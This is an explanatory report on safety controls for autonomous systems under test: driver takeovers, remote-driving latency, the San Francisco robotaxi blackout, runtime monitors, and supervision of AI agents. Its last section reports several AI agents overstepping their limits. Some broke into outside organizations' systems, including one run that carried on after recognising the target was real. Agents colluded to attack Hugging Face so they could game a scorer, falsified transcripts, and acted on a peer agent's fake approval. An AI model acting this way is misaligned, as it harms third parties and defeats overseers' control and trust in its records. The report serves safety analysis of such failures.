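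A display that assists drivers can make emergency takeovers somewhat steadier. In a test described in *Ozone* (2026), one such display reduced the variation in the car's heading by 22% and in its speed by 6%.

An operator who knows what is going on may still take over badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites studies in which drivers with better situation awareness did not take over more smoothly or safely. Mental load seemed to matter more. A test director should therefore stay off the radio for the first seconds after a takeover and save questions about what happened for later.

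### Abrupt or gradual transfer

People drive badly just after they take control, so the software could keep helping for a few seconds instead of giving up control all at once. With *shared control*, the person and the software act on the wheel at the same time, and the person can feel how the software is steering.

*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) describes the transfer of control with a number α, which rises from 0 when the software has full authority to 1 when the driver has it. In an abrupt switch, α jumps from 0 to 1. In a linear transfer lasting four seconds, it reaches 0.25 after one second and 0.5 after two. In an S-shaped transfer, α changes more slowly at the start and end. The paper's own method also takes the driver's performance into account, giving the software more authority when the car strays from a reference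 path or points the wrong way. In simulated lane changes with a human driver, this method reduced deviations from the path and the driver's effort compared with conventional strategies.

This works well if the reference path is right, but in a silent failure the operator may be trying to leave that path. If the operator at the cones swerved away from the planned path, the adaptive method would treat the swerve as poor driving and make the software steer harder towards the cones.

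Even a simple fade-out of the autopilot's steering torque could interfere with the driver's steering. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), the comparison method reduced the autopilot's torque on the wheel by 2.5 newton metres each second once the driver had a firm grip. If the autopilot starts at 5 newton metres, it keeps applying torque for two seconds, during which a truck at 40 kilometres an hour travels 22 metres.

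Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested 32 drivers in a simulator and found that shared control improved safety overall. When another vehicle braked suddenly, however, shared control widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some of them found it mentally demanding. A team whose operator also finds it demanding may not see the average improvement.

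*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of silent failures. The 24 drivers overtook traffic while the automation steered towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly not detected. In one mode, the driver and the automation shared the wheel throughout, while in the other, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied a small torque. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the vehicle understood them. Drivers said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go increased it. The researchers call these results preliminary. The drivers also never had to take over completely, because the car held its speed automatically.

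For a test vehicle, the choice between a gradual and an abrupt transfer can depend on who starts the takeover. If the truck signals for a takeover 150 metres before the roadworks, its path is probably still good, and a gradual transfer gives the operator time to get used to the steering. If the operator takes the wheel unprompted, they have probably seen something the software did not detect, and the software should give up control at once. An abrupt switch also needs less software, which makes it easier to test and to keep independent of the driving program.

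### Handing over to another operator

In long tests, people also need to hand control to one another. In the US Air Force, a drone's mission crew takes control from the launch crew in a *gaining handover*. The Air Force's *AIB reports*, a list of accident investigations, includes an MQ-1B Predator that was lost in August 2017 after a normal gaining handover. The pilot saw the aircraft make an unrecoverable manoeuvre without any control input. The summary doesn't link the crash to the handover, but such a case is a good reason for the outgoing crew to stay at its console for a few minutes after a handover.

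The incoming operator needs to know more than the vehicle's position and speed. At Nogales, the pilot who set up the mission had programmed the aircraft to fly at 9,000 feet if it lost its control link, although it was cleared for 15,000. One of the pilots also moved a waypoint in the lost-link route during the flight. The accident pilot recalled a normal briefing at 3 a.m. and was told that nothing had changed. It is unclear whether the briefing covered the pre-takeoff lockups, which would have been the most useful thing to tell him.

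A short written list makes it less likely that the outgoing operator will leave something out of the handover. It should cover the current mode, any parameters that differ from the approved set, faults and how the crew has been working around them, alarms that are switched off, and the next decision the operator will face. The incoming operator then reads out the main values from their own display, and the outgoing operator checks them against the other display. They match the controls and say aloud who has control. The outgoing operator keeps flying or driving until the incoming operator has confirmed taking control.

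The team should hand over control at a quiet moment, with the truck parked or the aircraft in level flight well inside its boundary. They should avoid changing the operator and the console at the same time, because if something goes wrong, nobody will know which change caused it. The NTSB notes that flight tests of remotely piloted aircraft commonly require two pilots as well as safety officers. One pilot can then keep flying while the other works through the checklist.

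### Giving control back to the system

Returning control to the software takes as much care as taking it away, although there is usually more time. The vehicle should be within all its limits, and the operator should review the planned path before accepting it. The software then needs the right starting values for its controllers. The operator should keep their hands on the wheel until the software has driven correctly for a few seconds.

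The rule that the software stays off until the operator deliberately switches it on applies to steering as well as braking. George and colleagues used a mode for abrupt transfers in which the automation began to take back the steering once the driver's torque had stayed below 0.2 newton metres for more than one second. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that is a force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. The researchers chose a simple design, without warnings or takeover requests. In a test vehicle with this mode, an operator who steered around a motorcyclist and then relaxed their grip would hand the wheel back to software that still hadn't detected the motorcyclist.

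After a silent failure, the operator shouldn't return control to the software on the same stretch of road, even if everything looks normal again. The software will probably make the same mistake at the same cones. The operator can drive the truck back by hand while the engineers look for the cause in the log.

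## Remote takeover and automatic fallbacks

Driving the truck back by hand is harder from a control room than from the cab, because the operator sees the road late and the truck receives each command late. The truck also needs an automatic fallback in case the operator is busy with another vehicle or the radio link fails.

### The delay from camera to wheels

The delay has two parts, with the operator's reaction time in between. First, the camera captures the scene, a computer compresses the picture, the network carries it to the operator and the screen displays it. Then the operator's steering wheel produces a command, the network carries it to the vehicle and a motor turns the steering.

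In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the delay on a prototype vehicle in Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the operator's and the vehicle's steering wheels. When the vehicle's steering wheel moved, a small lamp lit up in front of its camera, and a light sensor on the operator's screen detected the lamp. The median total delay was 498 milliseconds over 5G and 516 over 4G, excluding human reaction time.

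| Part of the delay over 5G | Average |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing the picture | 39 ms |
| Sending the picture over the network | 15 ms |
| Unpacking the picture | 11 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms |
| Sending the command over the network | 10 ms |
| Turning the vehicle's steering | 270 ms |

The researchers estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting the other delays from the total. Even so, the network accounts for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds, so a faster network would help much less than a faster camera or steering motor.

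The vehicle stood still in a car park during these tests. A moving vehicle may pass through places with worse reception, but its steering may respond faster because wheels turn more easily when rolling. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, put this reduction in steering delay at about 163 milliseconds. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the earlier study used a less accurate method and its steering delays were around 800 milliseconds, compared with just over 300 in the newer study. The picture delay is more consistent between studies. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, found an average of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen in a Kia Soul.

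With a delay of half a second, a vehicle travels 2.2 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h) and 6.7 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h) before a command takes effect, even if the operator responds instantly. If the operator takes 1.14 seconds to respond, the average for the Californian test drivers, the distance at 30 mph grows to 22 metres. Those drivers were sitting in their vehicles, so a remote operator could well be slower.

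The turn also appears on the screen half a second after the operator turns the wheel. An operator who sees no response may turn the wheel further, then find that the vehicle has turned too much and overcorrect. Overcorrection is less of a problem when braking to a standstill because the operator doesn't have to keep adjusting the command. Provost and colleagues measured only steering, so a team has to test braking separately.

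It is unclear how much delay is acceptable. Provost and colleagues cite one study in which performance began to suffer at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable after 500, and a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds from another. The 500-millisecond figure comes from research on multiplayer computer games, so it is a weak basis for a safety limit on a truck.

A test team can instead decide how far the vehicle may travel during the delay and limit its speed accordingly. If the team allows 2 metres, the limit is about 14 kilometres an hour for a half-second delay and 7 for a one-second delay. The vehicle can measure the delay continuously and lower the limit when the link gets worse. The remote operator steered the truck through the first roadworks at a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, at which a vehicle travels only 0.7 metres in half a second.

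### Advising a vehicle and driving it

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their autonomous vehicles from a distance. Most of the replies describe *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can advise a truck about situations such as an unusual road closure, but cannot drive it.

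| Company | What the remote person may do | If the person or the connection is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Not described |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | The vehicle moves to a safe position, or keeps one, and stops |
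| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, send short movement commands and, as a last resort, drive | Not described |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The vehicle can drive on to a suitable place and pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The vehicle can drive without help or pull over |

Tesla's letter says its operators may take direct control only after every other intervention has failed. The vehicle must be moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and its software must grant access. Under direct control, it goes no faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere, the letter says direct control may start only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. The low speed keeps the distance travelled during the delay short, and the operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

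The line between advice and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo says in its letter that it has never used remote driving, but it also describes a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. An agent who chooses the angle and tells the car to move is doing something close to driving, even if the software still controls the wheels.

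Delay matters less for advice, because the software keeps avoiding collisions while it waits. In one example, a Waymo car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, and May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds. These figures cover only the time taken to send the information, so they are not comparable with the half second measured in Luxembourg. An assistant also needs time to look and decide, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes seconds.

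An important drawback of advice for a test team is that it works only if the driving software can carry it out, and that software may have failed. After a silent failure, the truck would not even send a request for advice. Senator Markey's office argues that a driverless vehicle needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel. That seems right, because a safety operator in the cab can still brake when the remote assistant has not noticed a problem.

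### How many vehicles one person can help

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, including the team that deals with collisions and other serious events. The company employs more than that because they work in shifts. Those on duty support a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, including any that are charging or under repair.

Waymo has about 43 vehicles per remote agent, but it says the agents do not monitor vehicles continuously. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) nevertheless describes them as "overseeing" the fleet. The system sends each request to a free agent with the right training from a common pool, so a request can wait even when other agents are free. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, and none of the seven companies disclosed how often its assistants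 intervene.

Pooling works well when requests arrive independently. Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That keeps 25 people busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of people needed at once has a standard deviation of about five and will almost never exceed 50, so 70 people are plenty.

The calculation fails when one event affects many vehicles. If 150 vehicles request help at once and 70 people are available to respond, 80 vehicles have to wait. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last ten vehicles wait one minute, which may be tolerable. If each takes five minutes, they wait ten minutes.

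A lasting surge in requests is worse than a sudden one. If every vehicle sends four requests an hour instead of one, 12,000 arrive each hour, but 70 people can answer only 8,400. The backlog grows by 60 a minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about 13 minutes to reach a person. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting vehicle may not send further requests. Waymo also says its vehicles resolve most of their requests before anyone answers.

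One person can drive only one vehicle at a time, so a team that relies on remote driving benefits much less from pooling operators across vehicles. With ten trucks and two remote drivers, a third truck that needs driving has to wait, even if the other seven are running well.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. The many requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

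A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the cars met more junctions with no working traffic lights in the evening, their requests increasingly overloaded the assistants.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, nearly two per car. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it, leaving up to 64 in which someone did.

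A car that drives on after ten minutes counts as a success in those figures, but it may already have blocked an ambulance. The city says one ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Firefighters also had to move a car at the substation where the outage began. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the backup channel was slow at the same time as the main one.

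SFMTA says it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout using its records. It also has no access to Waymo's data on where the cars stopped or for how long. Axios reports that the blackout knocked out cellular service too, so some cars may have lost contact altogether. Waymo blames the backlog of requests to its remote assistants. More assistants would shorten that backlog but could not help a car without a connection.

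Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That is fair, although the software's rule about when to ask for confirmation produced the surge. Waymo says it introduced the rule as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adjusting it to the size of the fleet. It also planned to give the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate less. That should reduce requests, but the cars will then have to make more decisions correctly without help.

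Problems continued after Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Cars already on the road still had to find somewhere to park and then return to their depots. A test director who waits until the operators are overloaded before stopping a run with many vehicles could also see problems continue after the stop.

Zoox describes a more cautious arrangement, in which it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. A test team can similarly set its number of vehicles according to the worst event that could affect them together, such as a dust storm or a failed radio mast. It can also answer requests in order of danger rather than arrival. With two operators and ten trucks, at least eight trucks must be able to wait safely.

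### Lost links and minimal-risk stops

A *lost-link routine* is the set of actions a vehicle takes when its communication channel fails. When the vehicle detects that messages have stopped, it waits for a preset time and then carries out the routine. Aircraft may circle or fly home, and road vehicles usually stop.

If the link to a remote assistant fails, the software keeps driving, but if the link fails while a person is driving remotely, nobody is in control until the vehicle responds. The vehicle could return control to its software, but the person may have taken over because the software could not cope. Braking is simpler, and from 10 mph, a vehicle that waits half a second and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 5.6 metres. Stopping distance increases with speed, which is another reason to limit the speed of remote driving.

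If the connection comes back while the truck is braking, the truck should finish the stop before it accepts a new driver. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth several times on a weak signal. Commands sent before the connection dropped must also expire, and May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands.

A lost-link routine can rely on equipment that has also failed, as the Predator B's engine had near Nogales. A team should therefore test the routine together with other faults, at least in simulation.

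When a road vehicle cannot continue, it usually falls back to a *minimal-risk stop*, coming to a standstill in the state that makes a crash least likely. The best available stop depends on which systems still work.

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | The brakes | A vehicle behind runs into it, or it blocks the road |
| Pull onto the roadside | The brakes, the steering and a view of the roadside | It hits someone or something beside the road |
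| Drive on to a chosen place | Nearly everything | The original fault gets worse on the way |

An automatic system can start with the best option and fall back to a simpler one if more equipment fails. But a fallback that is meant to carry "minimal" risk can still be a poor choice. A robotaxi waiting in its lane may keep its passenger safe while endangering a patient in the ambulance behind it. Stopped vehicles can also trap one another. Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre for internet law and policy, notes that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the blackout. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

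A closed test road makes it easier to stop safely, because the team can choose stopping places before the run and keep them clear. Reaching zero speed is not enough for a stop to count as safe.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Unlike a lost-link routine, which starts when messages stop, runtime assurance starts when the vehicle is about to break a limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the system under test. Deterministic means the same readings always produce the same response. For more on the method, the Department refers readers to *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, a 2015 paper by Scheidt and colleagues.

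Suppose the truck is driving towards the site boundary at 40 kilometres an hour. A typical design would work like this:

1. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the truck's position, speed and direction from its own sensors.
2. It predicts whether the truck could still stop inside the boundary if the driving software kept control until the next check. The truck moves 1.1 metres between checks. As long as the answer is yes, the monitor does nothing.
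3. When the answer is no, the monitor cuts off the driving software's commands and gives control to a simple, trusted controller. In this case, all the controller can do is hold the steering steady and brake.
4. The truck stops inside the boundary. The operator finds out what happened, and the team either drives the truck away by hand or restarts the software.

The prediction in the second step is essential because a monitor that acts only after the truck has crossed the boundary can report the crossing but not prevent it. The margin worked out earlier means the monitor has to act about 42 metres before the boundary.

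The monitor only has to check whether the trusted controller can still bring the truck to safety, so it doesn't need to evaluate the driving software or its plan. The Department says runtime assurance can therefore work with any algorithm, however complex, that meets its interface requirements. This is particularly useful in testing, because a team can change the driving software every day and keep the same monitor. The Department also expects teams to explore more aggressively with this protection.

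It is less clear how much the monitor itself should use artificial intelligence. The Department suggests that machine learning may help to detect anomalies, but a learned detector could be as difficult to verify as the software it monitors. A team could use such a detector only to warn the operator, and use a simple rule to determine when to switch to the fallback.

Engineers should also test the third step separately. The trusted controller may take over when the truck is already turning or sliding, so the tests should start it from the worst states the monitor allows.

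After a recovery or an override, the driving software should stay off until someone deliberately restarts it. If the system must continue without a person, it needs a wider margin for returning control to the software than for taking it away. Otherwise, it may switch back and forth near the boundary.

The monitor uses computing power and makes the system more complicated, and the team has to verify it too. Running it on a separate computer avoids slowing the driving software but adds equipment that can fail.

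### False trips

A monitor can also switch when there is no danger. The Department's list of drawbacks leaves out these *false trips*, although they are likely to cause a test team a lot of trouble. Each one ends a run or spoils its data, and sudden braking may surprise a driver behind.

Even small position errors can cause them. Suppose the truck drives parallel to the line at which the monitor switches. The monitor reads the truck's position ten times a second, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 metre.

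| Distance from the line | False trips |
|---|---|
| 3 metres | About 49 an hour |
| 4 metres | About one an hour |
| 5 metres | About one in 97 hours |

Planning the route 2 metres further from the line therefore eliminates nearly all the false trips. For a truck that has to stay 3 metres from the line, a position sensor with half the error would reduce them even more. These figures are based on independent errors, but real navigation errors can last for several seconds. The number of separate trips would therefore be different, and waiting for several bad readings in a row would help less.

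Delaying the response is also risky, as with Uber's one-second pause in the Tempe crash. It is better to reduce false trips with a cleaner measurement or a route with more room. If the only remaining option is to loosen the limit, someone with authority over safety should decide, because the engineers who want to finish the test have a reason to approve it.

### Where safe operation ends

Limiting each value separately can still allow dangerous combinations. Suppose the truck may drive at up to 40 kilometres an hour and take bends with a radius as small as 10 metres. Each limit is reasonable on its own, but taking a 10-metre bend at 40 kilometres an hour would produce a sideways acceleration of 12.3 metres per second squared, and the truck would slide or tip over.

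If the truck can safely take 3 metres per second squared, the team could lower the speed limit to 20 kilometres an hour everywhere. That would be safe but would rule out most of the test. A combined limit is better:

speed² / bend radius ≤ 3 metres per second squared

The truck may then drive at 40 kilometres an hour on any bend with a radius of at least 41 metres, and has to slow down for tighter ones. But the safe acceleration depends on the load, the slope and the grip of the road. With six such variables and ten values for each, there are a million combinations. Engineers cannot test them all on the road, and the monitor has to find the right limit within a tenth of a second. Engineers can calculate many of the limits beforehand and assume the worst case where they are unsure, but this assumption causes more false trips.

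Other dangers, such as the cones at the second roadworks, cannot be expressed as a formula. A monitor that uses the driving software's cameras and object detection may miss them just as the driving software does.

One partial answer is to monitor the assumptions behind the design. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a two-stage method. Before the run, engineers model the system and its surroundings mathematically and use a program to check that the model meets a safety requirement. During the run, a monitor checks whether the real surroundings still match the model's assumptions. If they don't, the system enters a passive safe state.

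For example, the engineers may have shown that the truck can always stop for a person who walks no faster than 2 metres per second. If a sensor detects somebody moving at 4 metres per second, that result no longer applies, and the truck should stop even though it has not broken any limit. The method works only for assumptions that someone wrote down and a sensor can check. At the second roadworks, the monitor would have needed an independent way to detect the unfamiliar pattern of cones.

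### When the operator and the monitor disagree

An operator may want to do something that the monitor forbids, and airliners handle this conflict in two ways. In normal operation, the flight computers of an Airbus A320 limit the bank angle to 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. On a Boeing 777, the controls start to resist beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

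The case for letting the monitor override the operator is strongest when the operator is remote. The monitor reads the vehicle's state directly, while the operator sees a delayed picture and sends commands that take more time to arrive. The monitor can also stop a mistaken or malicious command. Nuro says its vehicles override any remote assistant's input that could create a safety risk. Tesla lets a remote operator drive, but caps the speed and leaves the software to decide whether to grant access.

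That protection works only if the vehicle recognizes the danger. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. His office replies that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on the claim. A more general reason for doubt is that a vehicle often asks for help because it cannot interpret a scene, so it may lack the information to notice that the answer is wrong.

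The argument for letting the operator override the monitor is that the monitor may act on wrong or incomplete information. Its position sensor may be faulty, or someone may have entered the wrong boundary. Breaking a limit can also be the lesser harm. If a person runs in front of the truck near the edge of the site, swerving across the boundary into an empty field is better than staying inside it, but a monitor that checks only the boundary would prevent the swerve.

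A workable rule for most tests is that the operator can nearly always override the system to stop or slow down, but must take a separate, deliberate action, such as holding down a button, to exceed a limit. The system should log each such action. A safety operator in the cab can reasonably be allowed to exceed limits because they see the road without delay, but a remote operator should be allowed to do so only at very low speed.

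A few limits should apply to everyone on the test team. For example, people outside the test range have not agreed to take part, so an operator should not be able to switch off the protection that keeps an uncrewed aircraft away from them. The team has to decide on these limits before the run, and the operator has to know them. Otherwise, a driver could discover on a level crossing that the monitor is preventing the truck from moving, with no time to settle whether the driver should be able to override it.

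## Supervising software agents under test

A software agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that can use tools to act on a computer, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*, and one test run can contain thousands. An agent can leave its test area just as a truck can, but its boundary consists of network rules and passwords, so nobody sees the agent cross it. In 2026, agents from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI got into other organizations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

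### The three controls for an agent

Suppose a team is testing an agent that deletes outdated customer records. The agent works on a copy of the company's database, and the real database is on the same network.

| Control | Driverless truck | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting mission parameters | Route, speed limit, site boundary | Task, permitted targets, credentials, network access, spending limit |
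| Monitoring status | Position, planned path, mode | Record of tool calls and their effects |
| Taking manual control | Steering and braking | Pausing the agent, editing its plan, completing a step by hand |

A team can state a limit in the *prompt*, the agent's written instructions, or enforce it from outside. For example, the prompt can say "Do not touch the real database", but a password that opens only a copy of the database keeps the agent out of the real one even if it ignores the prompt. A spending limit needs to cover the total as well as each purchase, because 200 purchases of €5 would all pass a €10 limit per purchase but cost €1,000 together.

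The record of actions should show when the agent acted, which account it used and what changed. A single line such as "deleted 412 records from the copy" is more informative to the operator than 412 separate entries. The database should write this record, not the agent.

A pause normally takes effect between tool calls, so if the database has already started a long deletion, the operator may have to cancel it separately. The operator can edit the plan, for example by removing a step that deletes the backups. The operator can also complete a step by hand, such as confirming a payment, so that the agent never holds the payment details. Before resuming, the agent has to reread its files, or it may undo the operator's changes.

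### Approving every action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, originally required the user to approve every file change and every operating system command by default. Users therefore could not start a long task and walk away.

In the newer auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Auto mode became the default for new sessions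 on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar "auto-review" mode. According to OpenAI, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or sends it to the user for confirmation.

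People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

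Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply set harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Of these, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger was not among the common reasons, so a user who interrupts often might still approve a dangerous command.

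Anthropic tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. At one point, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding a human check to the automatic one would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that the classifier passed also looked harmless to people, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

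The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking users for approval doesn't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely solved another problem, malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

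Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, though rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach. A test team could therefore have the operator approve the plan and any step that can't be undone, and leave the rest to automatic checks. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would need approval for about eight of them.

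### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for cases where a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model got into the real systems of an outside organization. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompt, the agent had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

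| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model, one run | Got into a company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

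Reading the prompt back would have reinforced the mistake, because the prompt contained exactly what Anthropic intended. A useful check would have been to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before the first run.

The false statement in the prompt also made the error more harmful, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet with clear instructions in the prompt about which systems were out of scope. That may be true, but a prompt is a weak safeguard for a model like Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognizing that its target was real.

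Nobody stopped the runs, because nobody knew about them. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review on 23 July. The two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything either. Spot checks would probably have missed the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. An automatic alert for any outside connection would have covered every run and seldom raised a false alarm, since a sealed test should have no such connections.

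Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intend. This description fits the network error well but the four Opus 4.7 runs less well. Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

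OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that it had deliberately closed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July 2026. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

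The task itself contributed to this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. An agent's mission parameters should therefore include a way to give up, such as a time limit and credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done.

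People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden internet access | Those who led the response in July did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
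| 5 July | An alert came after the agents had overloaded an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of accounts | OpenAI began stopping the active runs |

The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time the last alert came. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

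OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. A better monitor would not have helped unless somebody had clear instructions to stop the run after an alert.

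The investigation also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts of the agents' actions METR examined were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally receive. Both could be right if the monitors use a separate record, but an outsider can't easily check. A test team should keep at least one record on equipment the agents can't reach.

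An agent can also act on a false approval. One agent held back because it had concluded that the attack was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Permission should count only if it comes through a channel that agents cannot write to.

### Where the comparison with a truck fails

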